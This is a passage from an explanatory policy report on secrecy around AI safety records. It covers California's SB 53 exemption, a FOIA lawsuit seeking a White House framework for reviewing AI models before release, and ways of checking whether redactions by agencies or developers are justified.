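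Some results would be hard to classify. The pace of AI research, for example, is a safety matter under Anthropic's own policy. A single figure for how much research had sped up would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models, but a list of how much each new training technique had contributed would reveal a great deal. The chemicals law's exclusion for manufacturing processes would be a reason to keep that list private.

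Neither the chemicals law's exception nor the emissions rule was written for information that criminals could use directly. EU bodies can still refuse to release emissions information on grounds of public security. In the United States, Congress faced this problem in 1999, when officials feared that terrorists would use chemical plants' worst-case accident scenarios to choose targets. It restricted publication online but let people read the scenarios in federal reading rooms, where they could take notes but not make copies. That compromise is reasonable for a list of plants but would be too risky for the instructions in a biological test, because a reader could memorise or write down the crucial step.

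### California's closed files

California avoids disputes over individual passages by exempting whole categories of AI records from its public-records law. The exemption covers incident reports and summaries of internal risk that developers file under SB 53 (Silberman and Craig, 2025, *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)*). A resident therefore can't use that law to get even the date of an incident from a report on the grounds that the date is neither a secret nor dangerous.

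The state's annual reports, which begin in January 2027, may not stay anonymous. Silberman and Craig cite a forecast that only about ten models would reach SB 53's computing threshold by 2026, so even a short description of an incident could identify the company. Officials could still publish the type of harm and how many days the developer took to notice it. This would carry less risk of identifying anyone, especially if officials grouped several incidents together.

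One advantage of the blanket exemption over FOIA is that a developer knows in advance that rivals can't get its report through a records request, so it has less reason to write a vague one. But the public has to rely on the state's emergency services office to notice when a report is still vague.

### The request for the White House's review framework

Government rules for AI can be as hard to obtain as companies' test results. The June 2026 order also told agencies to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. The government would get access for up to 30 days before other organisations did, and would help select "trusted partners" for early access. The order classified the process for measuring models' cyber abilities, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that it did not classify the framework.

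On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, government staff went over the framework with AI companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that Nvidia employees took part and that companies without an invitation remained uninformed.

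Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text on 7 August, along with records about the participating companies and the framework's legal basis. On 1 September it sued four agencies, with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director as the lead defendant. The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that nearly all the useful material was blacked out, though he learned that two senior officials had taken part in the conversation.

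In mid-September the group narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month. On 30 October the cyber director's office, writing for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

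| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. Under Exemption 5, the government claimed the privileges for deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. It also said it could not reasonably separate any releasable information from the rest of the 60 pages.

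### Whether a finished framework is deliberative

The claim that the framework is deliberative looks weak. Agencies normally can't use the deliberative process privilege for a policy they have adopted, and there is substantial evidence that the government adopted this one. The document is dated the day before the order's deadline, an official called the framework complete, and the government explained it to the companies that would use it. The emails naming trusted partners suggest that at least part of the review process was already running.

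Some evidence suggests that the framework may not have been final. On the day of the industry meeting, Forlini (2026) wrote in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether the framework was final. The document of 31 July might also be a last draft, but then a final version should exist, and the government's list does not include one. The government could argue that a voluntary framework is only an opening proposal to companies, but it would then have to explain why an official had called it complete.

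Withholding the draft order is much easier to defend. Staff wrote it nine days before the president signed the final version, and it reportedly includes discussion of legal authority with government lawyers. Releasing it would expose the kind of advice the privilege protects. However, the government also cited this draft as its record of the framework's legal authority. If no other document explains that authority, the public can't learn what it is without reading privileged advice.

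The presidential privilege could protect the framework even if it is final. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had shared widely and put into effect. She did not think the privilege covered a policy that had circulated so far beyond the president's advisers. The AI framework has gone further, to people outside the government.

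The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark that the framework was unclassified. An agency can sometimes classify a record later, but it must follow special procedures. Judges usually defer to specific predictions of harm. According to FOIA Advisor, a website that tracks these cases, a judge ruled for the Commerce Department in April 2026 after it explained that releasing proposals to restrict exports to foreign companies would reveal sensitive intelligence targets. The cyber director's office would have to explain the danger of releasing its seven pages just as specifically. It could also black out any classified threshold and release the rules around it.

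The Exemption 3 claim relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. It isn't obvious why the Act would cover a policy the government wrote itself. The claim would help the agency if it succeeded, because Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold information without foreseeing any harm from disclosure.

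The government says the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. A developer may well keep its customers' names private, so Exemption 4 could cover them. But the government itself decided to clear customers for early access. Officials could black out the names and release the rest of the emails, including any conditions on access, unless the wording would reveal who the customers are.

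Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November, and no judge appears to have ruled by early December. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public would not get any model's test results, because it told the court it was not asking for the classified benchmarks. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that people "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" while the government's evaluations are secret.

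### Four ways to check what someone has withheld

A requester has to argue about documents that only the other side has read. In the early 1970s Robert Vaughn, a law professor, ran into this problem when he sought government evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit ordered the government to itemise what it was withholding and justify each part. Lawyers now call such a list a Vaughn index. It is one of four checks that a law could also apply to developers' redactions:

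| Check | Who decides | Main cost | Relabelling facts as advice | Keeping no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughn index | The record-holder writes it; a judge settles disputes | Staff time and legal fees | Often works, because readers see only the label | Works |
| Private inspection | A judge | The judge's time | Usually fails if the judge understands the document | Works |
| Auditor with full access | The auditor, though someone else may control publication | Weeks of expert work | Usually fails | Harder, because auditors can check logs and question staff |
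| Release after a delay | The legislature, in advance | Little money, but the information is old | Pointless if everything comes out | Works |

A Vaughn index is only as informative as its descriptions. A developer could put the 62% score in an annex to a memo and list the document as "recommendation to the advisory group". A stricter index would list each test separately, with its date, the model version and the ground for withholding the result. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked what proportion of each document was exempt and how the exempt parts were spread through it. These details are useful because an agency that has to report only two exempt lines, both on page four, will find it difficult to justify withholding all seven pages.

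An index also can't include records that nobody kept. Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which companies joined GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but no document on the government's list fits that description. The terms may not exist in writing, or the agencies may have missed them.

Requests and lawsuits take time and money. Protect Democracy asked the court to make the agencies process its request faster, arguing that the information could be out of date within weeks. The group received its index twelve weeks after its request, which is fast by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people made a record 1.7 million federal requests in the last fiscal year and that the education department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one. A developer could release and replace a model in that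 time. As for money, the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions* lists a September 2026 award of $56,943 in legal fees to someone who had sought records about a 1962 raid in the Philippines.

A judge who inspects records privately can read the text instead of relying on labels. Judge McFadden could easily do this with the media agency's three-page report, and 60 pages about the AI framework would not take much longer. But judges don't have to inspect records. *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026* (Mulvey, 2026) describes a judge who found the CIA's explanation plausible, refused to inspect its records, and stated that an agency is entitled to a presumption that it has disclosed what it should.

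A requester can't answer arguments about text that only the judge and the government have seen. The Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence & Sec. Agency* (2025) describes a dispute over Elon Musk's security clearances in which a judge rejected the government's reasons for withholding a document but let it propose redactions privately. The *New York Times* later complained that the government had never specifically justified some of the redactions. According to the Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026), the judge upheld the redactions, partly because some of the text fell outside the newspaper's request.

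AI evaluations would also strain a judge's time and expertise. METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. A judge could read a sample or appoint an expert, as a court did in the 1980s for thousands of pages about the failed rescue of American hostages in Iran. Without expert help, a judge might not notice that a paragraph labelled "advice on elicitation" contained the settings needed to interpret a score.

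Of the four checkers, only an auditor has a good chance of discovering that a record is missing. She can compare a published summary with the test logs, look for runs that the company left out, and ask engineers about conversations that nobody wrote down. But this takes a lot of expert work. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Anthropic still controlled which non-public facts METR could publish. For an audit to work as a check on redactions, the auditor would need the right to say which ones were unjustified, and a regulator would need the power to reverse them. The company should not be able to choose an auditor for being lenient.

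Delayed release requires the least judgment. If a law made every safety record public after, say, three years, a developer would gain nothing by calling a score "advice", because the advice would be released too. The delay would also protect most commercial secrets for as long as they were valuable. Instructions for growing a pathogen would still be dangerous after the delay, so someone would still have to review those. Delayed release also would not help a hospital that wants to know whether the model it is using today is safe.

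Staff who know that their words will eventually be public can also stop writing them down, or delete them before they are released. Delayed disclosure therefore works only if developers must keep records. SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years, but not every memo and transcript behind those documents.
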